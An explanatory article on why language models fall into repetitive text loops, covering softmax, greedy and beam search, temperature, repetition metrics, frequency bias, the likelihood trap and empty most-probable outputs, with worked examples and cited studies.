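# Why language models fall into repetitive loops, and what sampling methods and penalties do about it

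## How a language model chooses each next word

A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Chatbots, coding assistants and story generators write by repeating this estimate, adding a word or part of a word each time. One long-standing failure of this process is the repetitive loop, in which the model writes the same text again and again, word for word, often until it reaches a length limit.

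Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) include a typical example of a repetitive loop in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the opening of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in an Andean valley. The model's continuation starts plausibly, with a study in a scientific journal by researchers from Mexico's national university. Then it repeats the university's name: "UNAM/Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/", and so on.

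The same model did not loop when given the same opening but a different rule for picking words. It wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who speak a "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". Both runs began from identical probabilities, so the difference came from decoding, the general name for any rule that turns a model's probabilities into text.

### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary that usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. At every step it computes one raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax converts them into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, then

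p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the results add up to 1. Every token therefore gets a probability above zero, however low its score. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

Suppose a text so far reads "The ship sailed into the" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only four tokens, "harbour", "bay", "storm" and "night", with logits of 1.61, 0.92, 0.41 and 0. Their exponentials are about 5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which are the model's next-token distribution for that context.

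After the decoding rule picks a token, the model adds it to the text and computes a new probability distribution for the next one. As the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes, this procedure works one token at a time and has no built-in check on whether a paragraph repeats an earlier one. It has no built-in target length either. Writing stops when the decoding rule picks a special end token, which has a probability like any other token in the vocabulary, or when the text reaches the software's token limit.

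The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

So if the model gives "harbour" 0.50 and then gives "at" 0.30, the two-token continuation "harbour at" has a probability of 0.15.

The parameters behind these numbers come from training. The standard method, maximum likelihood, adjusts them so that real text gets a high probability. Products of thousands of fractions are too small to work with comfortably, so the training program uses logarithms and minimises the loss

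L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

over all the tokens in the training text. If the real sentence went on with "bay", the loss at that step would be −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. For "harbour" it would be 0.69. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation really follows, so if half the ships in the training text sail into a harbour, the best possible answer is 0.50 and anything higher costs the model on the other half.

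Maximum likelihood training fits the whole distribution over next tokens but does not specify which token to pick when the model writes. During training the model predicts each token from real text, whereas in use it predicts from text that includes its own earlier output. Chatbots also go through post-training on instructions, preferences or rewards, which changes the probabilities but not the token-by-token procedure.

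### Rules for picking a token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the ship example it picks "harbour" every time, although the model puts half of the probability on other words. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same opening should always give the same text.

Greedy decoding can miss a more probable text because it keeps only the likeliest token at each step. If the likeliest token after "harbour" is "at", with probability 0.30, and the likeliest after "bay" is "of", with 0.90, then "harbour at" has a probability of 0.15 and "bay of" has 0.225, but greedy decoding has already discarded "bay". Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial texts, called beams. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. At each step, beam search extends every partial text with every token in the vocabulary,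 scores the results and keeps a fixed number of them. With two beams, it would keep both "harbour" and "bay" after the first step and rank "bay of" first after the second. Greedy decoding is beam search with one beam, while the unicorn passage was generated with 32.

Even with a wide beam, beam search only approximates the most probable text, because there are too many possible continuations to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. Beam search has been the usual choice in tasks such as translation, which are much less open-ended than continuing a story because, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, the input tightly limits what the output can say.

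Pure sampling draws the next token at random from the model's full distribution instead of searching for high-probability text. Over many draws it would write "harbour" half the time, "bay" a quarter of the time, "storm" 15% of the time and "night" 10%. A real vocabulary also includes tens of thousands of very improbable tokens, each with a small chance of being drawn. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a report about stranded whales this way, it produced the made-up word "umidauda", apparently for a kind of bird.

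Temperature adjusts the distribution before the draw. The softmax divides each logit by a number T:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. A lower temperature sharpens it by widening the gaps between logits, and a higher one flattens it. At T = 0.5, the four logits double, their exponentials become 25, 6.25, 2.25 and 1, and the probabilities change as follows.

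| Candidate | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| bay | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| storm | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| night | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Temperature changes the ratio between the candidates' probabilities but never their order. "Harbour" is five times as probable as "night" at T = 1 and 25 times as probable at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 1 and sampling turns into greedy decoding. Software therefore takes the most probable token when T is set to 0, although small variations between runs are still possible, according to Google's *Adjust parameter values*, a documentation page for its Gemini models. The same page suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1 if the model falls into endless generation. Temperature never excludes a candidate, unlike nucleus sampling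 and other kinds of truncation sampling, which remove the less probable tokens before the draw.

### Measuring surprise and repetition

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

When every token in a text has a probability of 0.25, the text has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely options at each step. If the options at every step were the four ship candidates, greedy decoding would produce text with a perplexity of 2, and pure sampling would give about 3.35.

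Researchers use perplexity in two ways. On human text that the model did not see in training, it measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. On the model's own output, it measures how predictable that output is to the model, and there is no reason to want it as low as possible. Holtzman and colleagues measured the perplexity of GPT-2 Large's output, using 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50 and text from a 16-beam search 1.48, which corresponds to a typical probability of about two in three for each token. Text from pure sampling had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text.

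A language model can predict human text well and still fall into loops when it generates its own. Welleck and colleagues trained a model by maximum likelihood on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia, and its perplexity on unseen articles was 25.64, close to the 24.92 of a leading system of the time. They then had it continue 50-word openings for 100 words each, using greedy decoding. On average, 44% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in the human originals.

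That percentage is the most common measure of repetition. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the share of repeated n-grams is

1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

The words "going to crash going to crash going to crash" contain six four-word sequences, of which three are distinct, so the share is 0.5. One of the model's real continuations, about a failing aircraft, repeated "We're going to crash" over and over and scored 0.787. Another, a sports biography that used nearly the same sentence structure with different dates in successive sentences, scored 0.277. The measure therefore detects repetition in degrees, and it counts reused sentence patterns as well as true loops.

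Some repetition is normal, so any measure of it needs a human baseline. Welleck and colleagues ran their model on human text and recorded its top candidate for each next word. That candidate had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human writer used.

Loop detectors classify each text as looping or not, and their thresholds differ widely. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row. By that test, 73.66% of greedy passages were stuck, compared with 28.94% from 16-beam search, 0.22% from pure sampling and 0.28% of human passages. The beam-search figure needs careful interpretation because wider beams score better on this test largely by producing shorter texts.

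Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied models that write a long chain of working before they answer. They flag a response if any 30-token span occurs in it at least 20 times, whether or not the copies are adjacent. For ordinary chat models, whose answers are shorter, they lowered the threshold to 10. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, require a span of at least 4 tokens to appear at least 5 times in a row and cover at least 60 tokens in total. A 4-token span must therefore appear 15 times in a row to count, while a 12-token span needs only 5.

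*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) instead measures repetition at each step of the writing. Its suffix-extension rate is the fraction of steps at which the new token continues a run of tokens that occurred earlier in the text. With a minimum run of four tokens, the rate was 12.4% across three open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters when nothing was done to prevent repetition. Some prompts called for exact copying, so part of that figure is legitimate reuse.

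Because of these differences, loop rates from different papers cannot be compared without checking each paper's definitions. All of the measures also depend on exact matches. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues examined, a small model working on a competition problem derived the same fact again and again before it began repeating a single statement. A detector that looks for identical spans can miss the first stage, even though it wastes the reader's time too.

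### Where loops occur today

Loops are now mostly a problem in small open models, especially when people run them on their own hardware in quantised form, with parameters stored at reduced precision to save memory. Weidmann and colleagues report that long chats are also prone to loops, and they still found loops, though at lower rates, in 4-bit versions of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. Quantisation may be less to blame than is often assumed. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that going from 4-bit to 2-bit storage added no loops on a set of 120 problems, though other researchers have found loops in 2-bit versions of reasoning models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

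How often a model loops also depends on the kind of text it is asked to write. Chen and Wang ran quantised models with their developers' recommended settings and asked for either prose or structured output such as JSON records, tables and logs. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose and 21% of its structured answers. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its prose and 16% of its structured answers.

Loops are also common when models reason at low temperature, especially in distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a larger one. Pipis and colleagues found that every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause loops, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Some providers have since stopped letting developers set the temperature on some models. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards,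 Google ignores any temperature a developer sends, and it plans to reject such requests in future models. The documentation for Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists temperature as fixed on one model. People who run open models themselves can still choose any decoding rule.

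## What it means for a word to be frequent

A common explanation for loops is that language models tend to choose frequent words and so keep repeating them. "Frequent" can refer to three quantities here, which often rank words differently. Corpus frequency is how often a word occurs in the training text. A token's probability is the chance the model assigns to it as the next token in one particular context. The count so far is how often the token has already occurred in the text the model is writing.

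Take the unfinished sentence "A lighthouse keeper lent his lighthouse key to another lighthouse", and treat each word as one token.

| Candidate for the next word | Corpus frequency | Probability here | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | very high | close to zero | 0 |
| keeper | low | high | 1 |
| lighthouse | low | close to zero | 3 |

Each candidate leads on one measure and trails on at least one other. Decoding rules use the probabilities, and repetition penalties use the count so far. Corpus frequency affects what a model writes only through the probabilities the model learned in training.

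That influence is visible inside the models. A language model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and researchers can train a probe that turns any layer's state into provisional probabilities for the next token. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common tokens dominate the top candidates in the early layers. To check that the probe was not causing this, the researchers trained another one with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated.

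Some of this preference for frequent tokens remains at the end of the computation. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of wrong answers to factual questions, reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.57 between a model's baseline logits and the logarithm of each token's corpus frequency. Removing the frequency-related part of the model's final state moved its choices towards rarer tokens, but corrected only 1.7–5.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.5–2.1% for a random change of the same size. Most of those errors therefore had some other cause.

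### How decoding exaggerates a preference

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.30 and nine other words just under 0.08 each. Pure sampling picks the most likely word 30% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks it. If the same choice comes up a hundred times in a text, the other nine words should appear about 70 times in total, but under greedy decoding they never appear.

Temperature covers the ground between these two results. Dividing every logit by T changes the ratio between two candidates' probabilities to

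p(i) / p(j) = exp((uᵢ − uⱼ)/T) = [exp(uᵢ − uⱼ)]^(1/T)

The expression in square brackets is the ratio at T = 1, so temperature raises that ratio to the power 1/T. In the example, the ratio is about 3.9 and the favourite's probability is 0.30. At T = 0.7 the ratio rises to 6.9 and the probability to 0.43. At T = 0.5 they are 14.9 and 0.62, and at T = 0.25 they are 221 and 0.96.

Decoding methods that favor probable words overuse common ones, because a common word fits many contexts and is often the top candidate. A rarer word such as "murmured" might have a probability of 0.05 in each of a hundred contexts without being the top candidate in any of them. Pure sampling would use it about five times, and greedy decoding would never use it.

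Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the word at rank r in natural text is roughly proportional to 1/rˢ, with the exponent s close to 1. *Mirostat* (2020) shows that if a model's probabilities follow the same law, temperature T changes the exponent from s to s/T. With s = 1, the top candidate is ten times as probable as the tenth at T = 1 and a hundred times as probable at T = 0.5.

### Do models overuse common words?

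Early measurements found that language models overuse common tokens, at least under greedy decoding. Welleck and colleagues recorded their Wikipedia model's top candidates for the next token in human text. These candidates included common tokens too often and contained 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the human text. The model's context was always human writing, so its own earlier output cannot have caused the shortfall. When the model generated continuations of a separate set of articles, it used 10,800 different tokens with greedy decoding and 9,500 with beam search, compared with 19,800 for the human writers.

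Welleck and colleagues argue that the probabilities themselves are at fault, and that maximum likelihood training gives too much weight to frequent words. The token counts alone cannot establish this, because even a model with perfect probabilities would show a reduced vocabulary if one recorded only its top candidates, for the same reason that "murmured" disappears above.

Pure sampling is a better test because it uses the whole distribution. Holtzman and colleagues estimated the Zipf exponent, which is higher when common words take a larger share of the text, for each of their sets of GPT-2 Large passages. Human text and pure sampling both scored 0.93, though pure sampling if anything used rare words slightly too often. Greedy decoding scored 1.00, as did top-k sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7. For this model, most of the overuse of common words therefore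 came from decoding. The exponent is a crude measure, however. Text from a 16-beam search scored 0.94, although its plotted word frequencies were plainly different from those of human text.

The old description doesn't fit current chat models well. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model rewrite eight collections of human documents, and added a ninth collection of ChatGPT's own answers. They estimated one Zipf exponent for the 2,000 most common words and another for the rest. The models spread their use of the common words more evenly than human writers did in eight of the nine collections, and their use of rarer words fell off more steeply in all nine. For one set of forum answers, the exponent for common words fell from 1.06 in the human text to 0.95 in the rewritten text, while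 the exponent for rare words rose from 1.65 to 1.85. The models replaced "important" with "significant" and dropped specialist words such as "catalyzes".

Huang and colleagues found much the same shifts at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. They suspect that post-training on human preferences flattened the use of common words. Since most of their texts were rewrites, the source documents also limited which words the model could use.

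In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 newer models 112 everyday writing tasks and compared their writing with human emails, blog posts, tweets and workplace chat from before ChatGPT. The models' writing had higher lexical diversity in all 72 pairings of a model with a kind of text. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, because the human texts were not answers to the same tasks. The models did use some words and characters unusually often, but corpus frequency does not predict which. For example, they used between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while all four human collections had almost none.

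Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that all nine frontier and near-frontier models they tested, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, used more rare combinations of words than human writers did. They also tested three versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and compared each one's text with paraphrases made by translating it into Japanese and back. The excess of rare combinations grew from the base version to the instruction-trained version, and again to the reasoning version, which suggests that post-training is the source.

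In Clark and colleagues' comparison of essays, the Llama models were among the closest to human writers in their mix of word combinations. Llama 3.1 8B was still one of the models that looped in Chen and Wang's tests, so a nearly human mix evidently does not protect a model from loops.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared 8 million tokens of human writing with 8 million tokens from a mixture of models. The human texts contained 122,758 different words, while the models' texts contained 46,260. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human texts and 2,787 times in the models' texts. A single answer can still have a varied vocabulary, even if thousands of answers use many of the same words and phrases. The models' texts may also cover fewer subjects, since they come from a set of prompts.

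### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, offer a more precise version of the frequency explanation. They start with a simplified generator that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain, and a table of probabilities describes it completely. Here is an example with a vocabulary of three words:

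| Previous word | Next: on | Next: and | Next: then |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| and | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| then | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Greedy decoding takes the largest entry in each row. After "on" it writes "and", and after "and" it writes "on", so the text runs "on and on and on" forever. Starting from "then" only delays the cycle by one word. Under pure sampling, "then" would make up 28% of a long text, but greedy decoding never returns to it.

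Whatever numbers we choose here, the generator will end up in a cycle unless it produces an end token. Its rule is fixed and depends only on the current word, so it always follows a given word with the same next word. With three words in the vocabulary, it must repeat one within three steps, and from then on it repeats the same sequence.

Fu and colleagues measure how prone a table is to repetition with a score called the average repetition probability:

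R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

B is the table. Multiplying it by itself gives the probabilities of getting from any word to any other in a given number of steps, and tr sums the probabilities of returning to the starting word. ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Sampling from the three-word table gives ζn = 3 and R of about 0.58. With greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so ζn = 1, every term in the sum equals 2, and R is infinite.

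On this account, the words most likely to cause repetition are those with high inflow. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after every possible previous word, or the total of its column in the table. "On" has the highest inflow, at 1.2, followed by "and" at 1.0 and "then" at 0.8. A word's frequency is also a sum of these probabilities, but it weights each one by how common the previous word is. "York" is fairly common because "New" is common, but its inflow is low because few other words lead to it. Fu and colleagues argue that high-inflow words cause repetition and that high-frequency words merely tend to be among them.

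They support this claim with an upper limit on R that rises with inflow. The limit can rise without R rising, so the proof shows that high inflow allows repetition, not that it causes it.

To reduce repetition, Fu and colleagues merge pairs of words in the training text. When one word follows another with a probability above some threshold, they fuse the two into a single token, such as "involved in". They repeat this until no pair exceeds the threshold, then train the model on the new vocabulary. In tests on Wikipedia text, the share of repeated n-grams was 0.156 with merging, 0.195 with nucleus sampling and 0.733 with greedy decoding. They had tuned merging and nucleus sampling to give output of roughly normal perplexity.

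Human readers saw less of a difference. They rated 120 texts from each method, and the average repetition scores were 3.40 for merging, 3.38 for nucleus sampling and 3.34 for greedy decoding. One sample from the merged model contains almost identical sentences saying that a battalion joined Operation Iraqi Freedom in January, March and April 1971. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, that merging only the high-inflow pairs that recur within a sentence worked about as well as merging all of them, which suggests that high inflow is not what makes merging these pairs effective.

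A larger problem is that the argument for an inevitable cycle requires a context to repeat, and real language models use long contexts. With a one-token context and a vocabulary of 50,000, a greedy generator must repeat a context within 50,000 steps. With two tokens the limit is 2.5 billion steps, and with 1,000 it is a number with about 4,700 digits. GPT-2's context holds up to 1,024 tokens, so no context repeated in the 200-token passages that Holtzman and colleagues generated. Yet nearly three-quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop.

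Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with longer memories by assuming that the previous word matters most and that earlier text adds only small random changes to the table. The extension also requires each word to have more than four possible successors on average, so it does not cover greedy decoding, where each word has only one.

### Where the paths end in real models

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested greedy decoding in 17 existing models that could see only the last two tokens at each step. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly wrote the most probable next token. Some runs ended up repeating a single token forever, which is the shortest possible loop. In eight of the 17 models, at least 30% of the starts ended in such a token and at least 30% finished on the same one.

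The paths tended to finish on common tokens, such as the newline that ends a paragraph, "The", "first" and "time". Corpus frequency is a better guide to these endpoints than inflow. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the main endpoint was in the top tenth of all tokens for inflow, but common tokens nearly always have high inflow. To separate the two factors, Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in corpus frequency. Only one of the 13 endpoints stood out from these neighbours for high inflow. The median endpoint ranked at the 32nd percentile, when chance would put it at the 50th. For three models whose endpoints were not English, the percentiles in their own languages were 6 for Spanish, 16 for Korean and 96 for Japanese.

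How often a word appears in the training corpus does not determine whether a model that reaches that word gets stuck repeating it. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size from four families, all trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text.

| Model | Commonest endpoint | Starts that finished there | Starts that ended in a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160M parameters | newline | 43% | 43% |
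| RWKV-4, 169M | newline | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | "side" | 46% | 5% |
| Mamba, 130M | "The" | 57% | 0% |

Pythia and RWKV-4 reached the newline about equally often, but only Pythia stayed on it. Larger models showed the same difference. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, finished on the newline from 59% of the starts, more often than most of the Pythia models, but ended in a self-repeating token from under 4%. The type of network does not explain the difference, since Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, the standard design, while RWKV and Mamba are not. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text largely determines which token the paths reach, and that some as yet unidentified property of the trained model determines whether that token follows itself. The families also differed in their optimisers, training schedules and ways of splitting text into tokens, any of which could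 be responsible.

The study has a narrow scope, as its author stresses. Its results describe models that see two tokens at a time, and nobody has established how those results relate to repetition in ordinary generated text. In the companion paper *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) widened the memory to 16 tokens, and self-repeating endpoints vanished in four of six models. Adding a fixed nine-token passage before the starting pair left four models with almost no self-repeating endpoints and two others with almost no other kind. The Pile was the only training text that several model families shared, and among those families only Pythia settled reliably on one token. The comparison also cannot overturn experiments that change the training data and measure the effect.

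Frequency bias therefore explains bland wording at low temperature and the tokens a generator with a very short memory tends to end up on. But it doesn't explain well why loops persist. GPT-2 got stuck repeating the Spanish name of a Mexican university, and Welleck and colleagues' model, continuing a sentence about the languages in a song, wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. Neither is common in English, but each had already appeared a few words earlier, and a model with a long memory tends to make a phrase more probable each time it recurs.

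## Why the most probable text is rarely good text

Greedy decoding and beam search both look for probable text, and a simple argument seems to justify them. A language model is trained to give high probability to text that people wrote, so a good model should give good writing a higher probability than gibberish. By this argument, the most probable text should be the best, and decoding should search for it.

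A language model can give nearly all good writing a higher probability than nearly all gibberish and still give the highest probability to a useless text. Probability also reflects how often a text would occur, which is different from how good it is. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) points out that "I don't know" is a common and reasonable reply in conversation, but a chatbot that gave it at every turn would be a poor conversation partner.

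### The most probable run of coin flips

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is 11 million times smaller.

Yet someone who flips this coin 100 times will almost certainly never see 100 heads. Only one sequence is all heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences contain exactly 60. Together those sequences have a probability of 8%, and most of the remaining probability belongs to sequences with slightly more or fewer heads.

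Statisticians call the most probable single outcome the mode. The typical set consists of the outcomes that are about as surprising as a random draw usually is. For runs of n flips, it contains every run x for which

|−(1/n) log P(x) − H| ≤ ε

H is the entropy, or the average surprise per flip, and ε is a small chosen margin. For this coin, H = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.673. With a margin of 0.05, the typical set contains all runs with 48 to 72 heads, and about 99% of random runs fall inside it. The all-heads run is the most probable one, but its average surprise is only 0.511, so it falls outside. As runs get longer, the share of random runs in the typical set approaches 100%, while the average surprise of the all-heads run stays at 0.511.

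Greedy decoding from a perfect model of a coin biased toward heads would write "heads" 100 times in 100 flips. That output is a loop, although nothing is wrong with the model. Pure sampling would produce an ordinary mixture of heads and tails.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a random draw almost never produces the most probable text, and that a reader would not want it anyway, because text that is as predictable as possible at every step carries almost no information. The coin example explains why the most probable text should be unusually predictable, but not why it should repeat a phrase. Coin flips are independent, whereas each word depends on the words before it.

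### What GPT-2 Large's most probable text looked like

Holtzman and colleagues found a similar gap in language when they measured GPT-2 Large in 2019. The table's last column converts each perplexity into the log probability of a 200-token passage.

| Source of the passages | Perplexity | Passages that ended in a loop | Log probability of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | −503 |
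| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | −81 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | −78 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | −625 |

These are natural logarithms, so the difference of 422 between the greedy and human passages means the greedy passage is about 10¹⁸³ times as probable.

Holtzman and colleagues found that human text is much less probable, token by token, than the text beam search produces. They argue that beam search therefore doesn't fail only because it misses good texts with even higher probabilities. They also found that token probabilities rise and fall sharply in human writing, rarely staying high for several tokens in a row, whereas in beam-search text they stay high.

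Pure sampling from a perfect model would produce text with the same average perplexity as human text, because both would follow the same distribution. GPT-2's samples had nearly twice the perplexity of human text, so the model gave too much probability to unlikely words. Nucleus sampling compensates by excluding those words.

### Do people avoid the obvious?

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation imply. A writer who made every word as predictable as possible would break those maxims. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that larger models trained by the same word-by-word method are unlikely to solve the problem.

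If writers seldom state the obvious, obvious statements are rare in the training text, and a model trained on that text should give them low probabilities. Predicting one token at a time does not prevent this, because the chain rule can express any distribution over whole texts as a series of next-token distributions.

Similar behaviour occurs where there is no conversation. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models of DNA continued sequences by greedy decoding, one nucleotide (a single letter of the genetic code) at a time. The most predictable continuations were mostly repetitive. Habits of polite conversation cannot explain this result, although the comparison with English is loose because natural DNA contains many repeats. Grice's maxims may help explain why people write as they do, but the most probable sequence from a perfect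 model of a biased coin is also untypical, and the maxims play no part there.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts that covered a wide range of probabilities under the model. Each text was a 30-token continuation of a given opening. Ratings generally rose with probability until the log probability reached about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this drop in quality among the most probable texts the likelihood trap.

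In one example, the opening was about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team that had won its first four games of the 2015 season. A sensible continuation about the team's players had a log probability of −74. A continuation made up of a few words followed by a copy of the opening was much more probable, at −14. A continuation of a different opening had a log probability of −229 and consisted mostly of garbled names.

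A turning point at a log probability of −58 over 30 tokens corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.5% of samples from one opening were less probable than this, so random sampling rarely reaches the trap, while a search for the most probable text leads directly to it.

Zhang and colleagues did not examine what causes the likelihood trap, and they estimated its turning point from only 100 texts, all of the same length. They tried to exploit the pattern with a method that favoured probable whole texts but discarded any beyond the turning point. The method performed poorly compared with ordinary token-by-token sampling, so the probability of a whole text is a weak guide to quality even outside the trap.

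Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, found that GPT-2 gave human text a higher probability on average than its own random samples, but a lower one than the repetitive text it produced with greedy decoding.

### Why the most probable translation is often empty

The most probable output is easier to study in machine translation, because sentences are short enough for an exact search. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a program that does this search. Adding a token always lowers a translation's log probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. It found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences.

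In one machine translation study, the model gave its highest total probability to an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. A 10-beam search scored 30.3, and it did better because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Holtzman and colleagues saw a similar effect in open-ended writing, where GPT-2 stopped immediately after the opening text when the search used 64 or more beams.

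The most probable output can be no text at all. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which a translation model received a Chinese headline about a bombing at a Thai tourist site. The model gave the empty translation a log probability of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. It gave "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" a log probability of −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. The empty output is very unlikely, but each individual sentence the model could write is even less likely.

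Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they say has a built-in bias towards short translations, but their follow-up test makes the problem look narrower. When they required exact search to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. The most probable translation of the right length was therefore good, at least for the 48% of sentences tested.

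Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the decoding rule. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. For English and German news, the distinct translations among those 1,000 covered only 7–9% of the total probability. For about half of the sentences, the beam-search translation was not in the sample. When the empty translation did appear, it appeared 1.2 times in 1,000 on average. The random translations matched human ones fairly well in length and word choice, and better than beam-search output did. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is close to arbitrary.

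But low probability alone cannot make the mode bad, because in the coin example each run with 60 heads is even less probable than the run with 100. Yoshida later agreed in a thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), that the mode is a poor summary of a model, but looked for what makes it bad. Beam search also beat single random translations in nearly all of Eikema and Aziz's tests. On sentences from outside the training material, it averaged 28.6 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, while random samples averaged 22.4.

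Yoshida and colleagues trace bad modes to small amounts of noise in the training data. Suppose that N outputs are equally good answers to a prompt, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty answer or a copy of the prompt. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The bad outputs become the most probable when

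ε > 10 / (N + 10)

| Number of equally good outputs | Share of bad examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (the abstract of a scientific paper, say) | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ % |

If one scientific abstract in a trillion were empty, the most probable output of a perfect model of abstracts would be an empty abstract, because any particular non-empty abstract would be even less likely. Random sampling from the same model would produce an empty abstract only about once in a trillion attempts.

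Yoshida and colleagues then found the exact mode, or most probable output, of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B for each of 1,000 prompts. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, but for only 16% and 7.7% in two versions trained further on complete answers. Some non-empty modes were also poor, and those from LLaMA often repeated the prompt.

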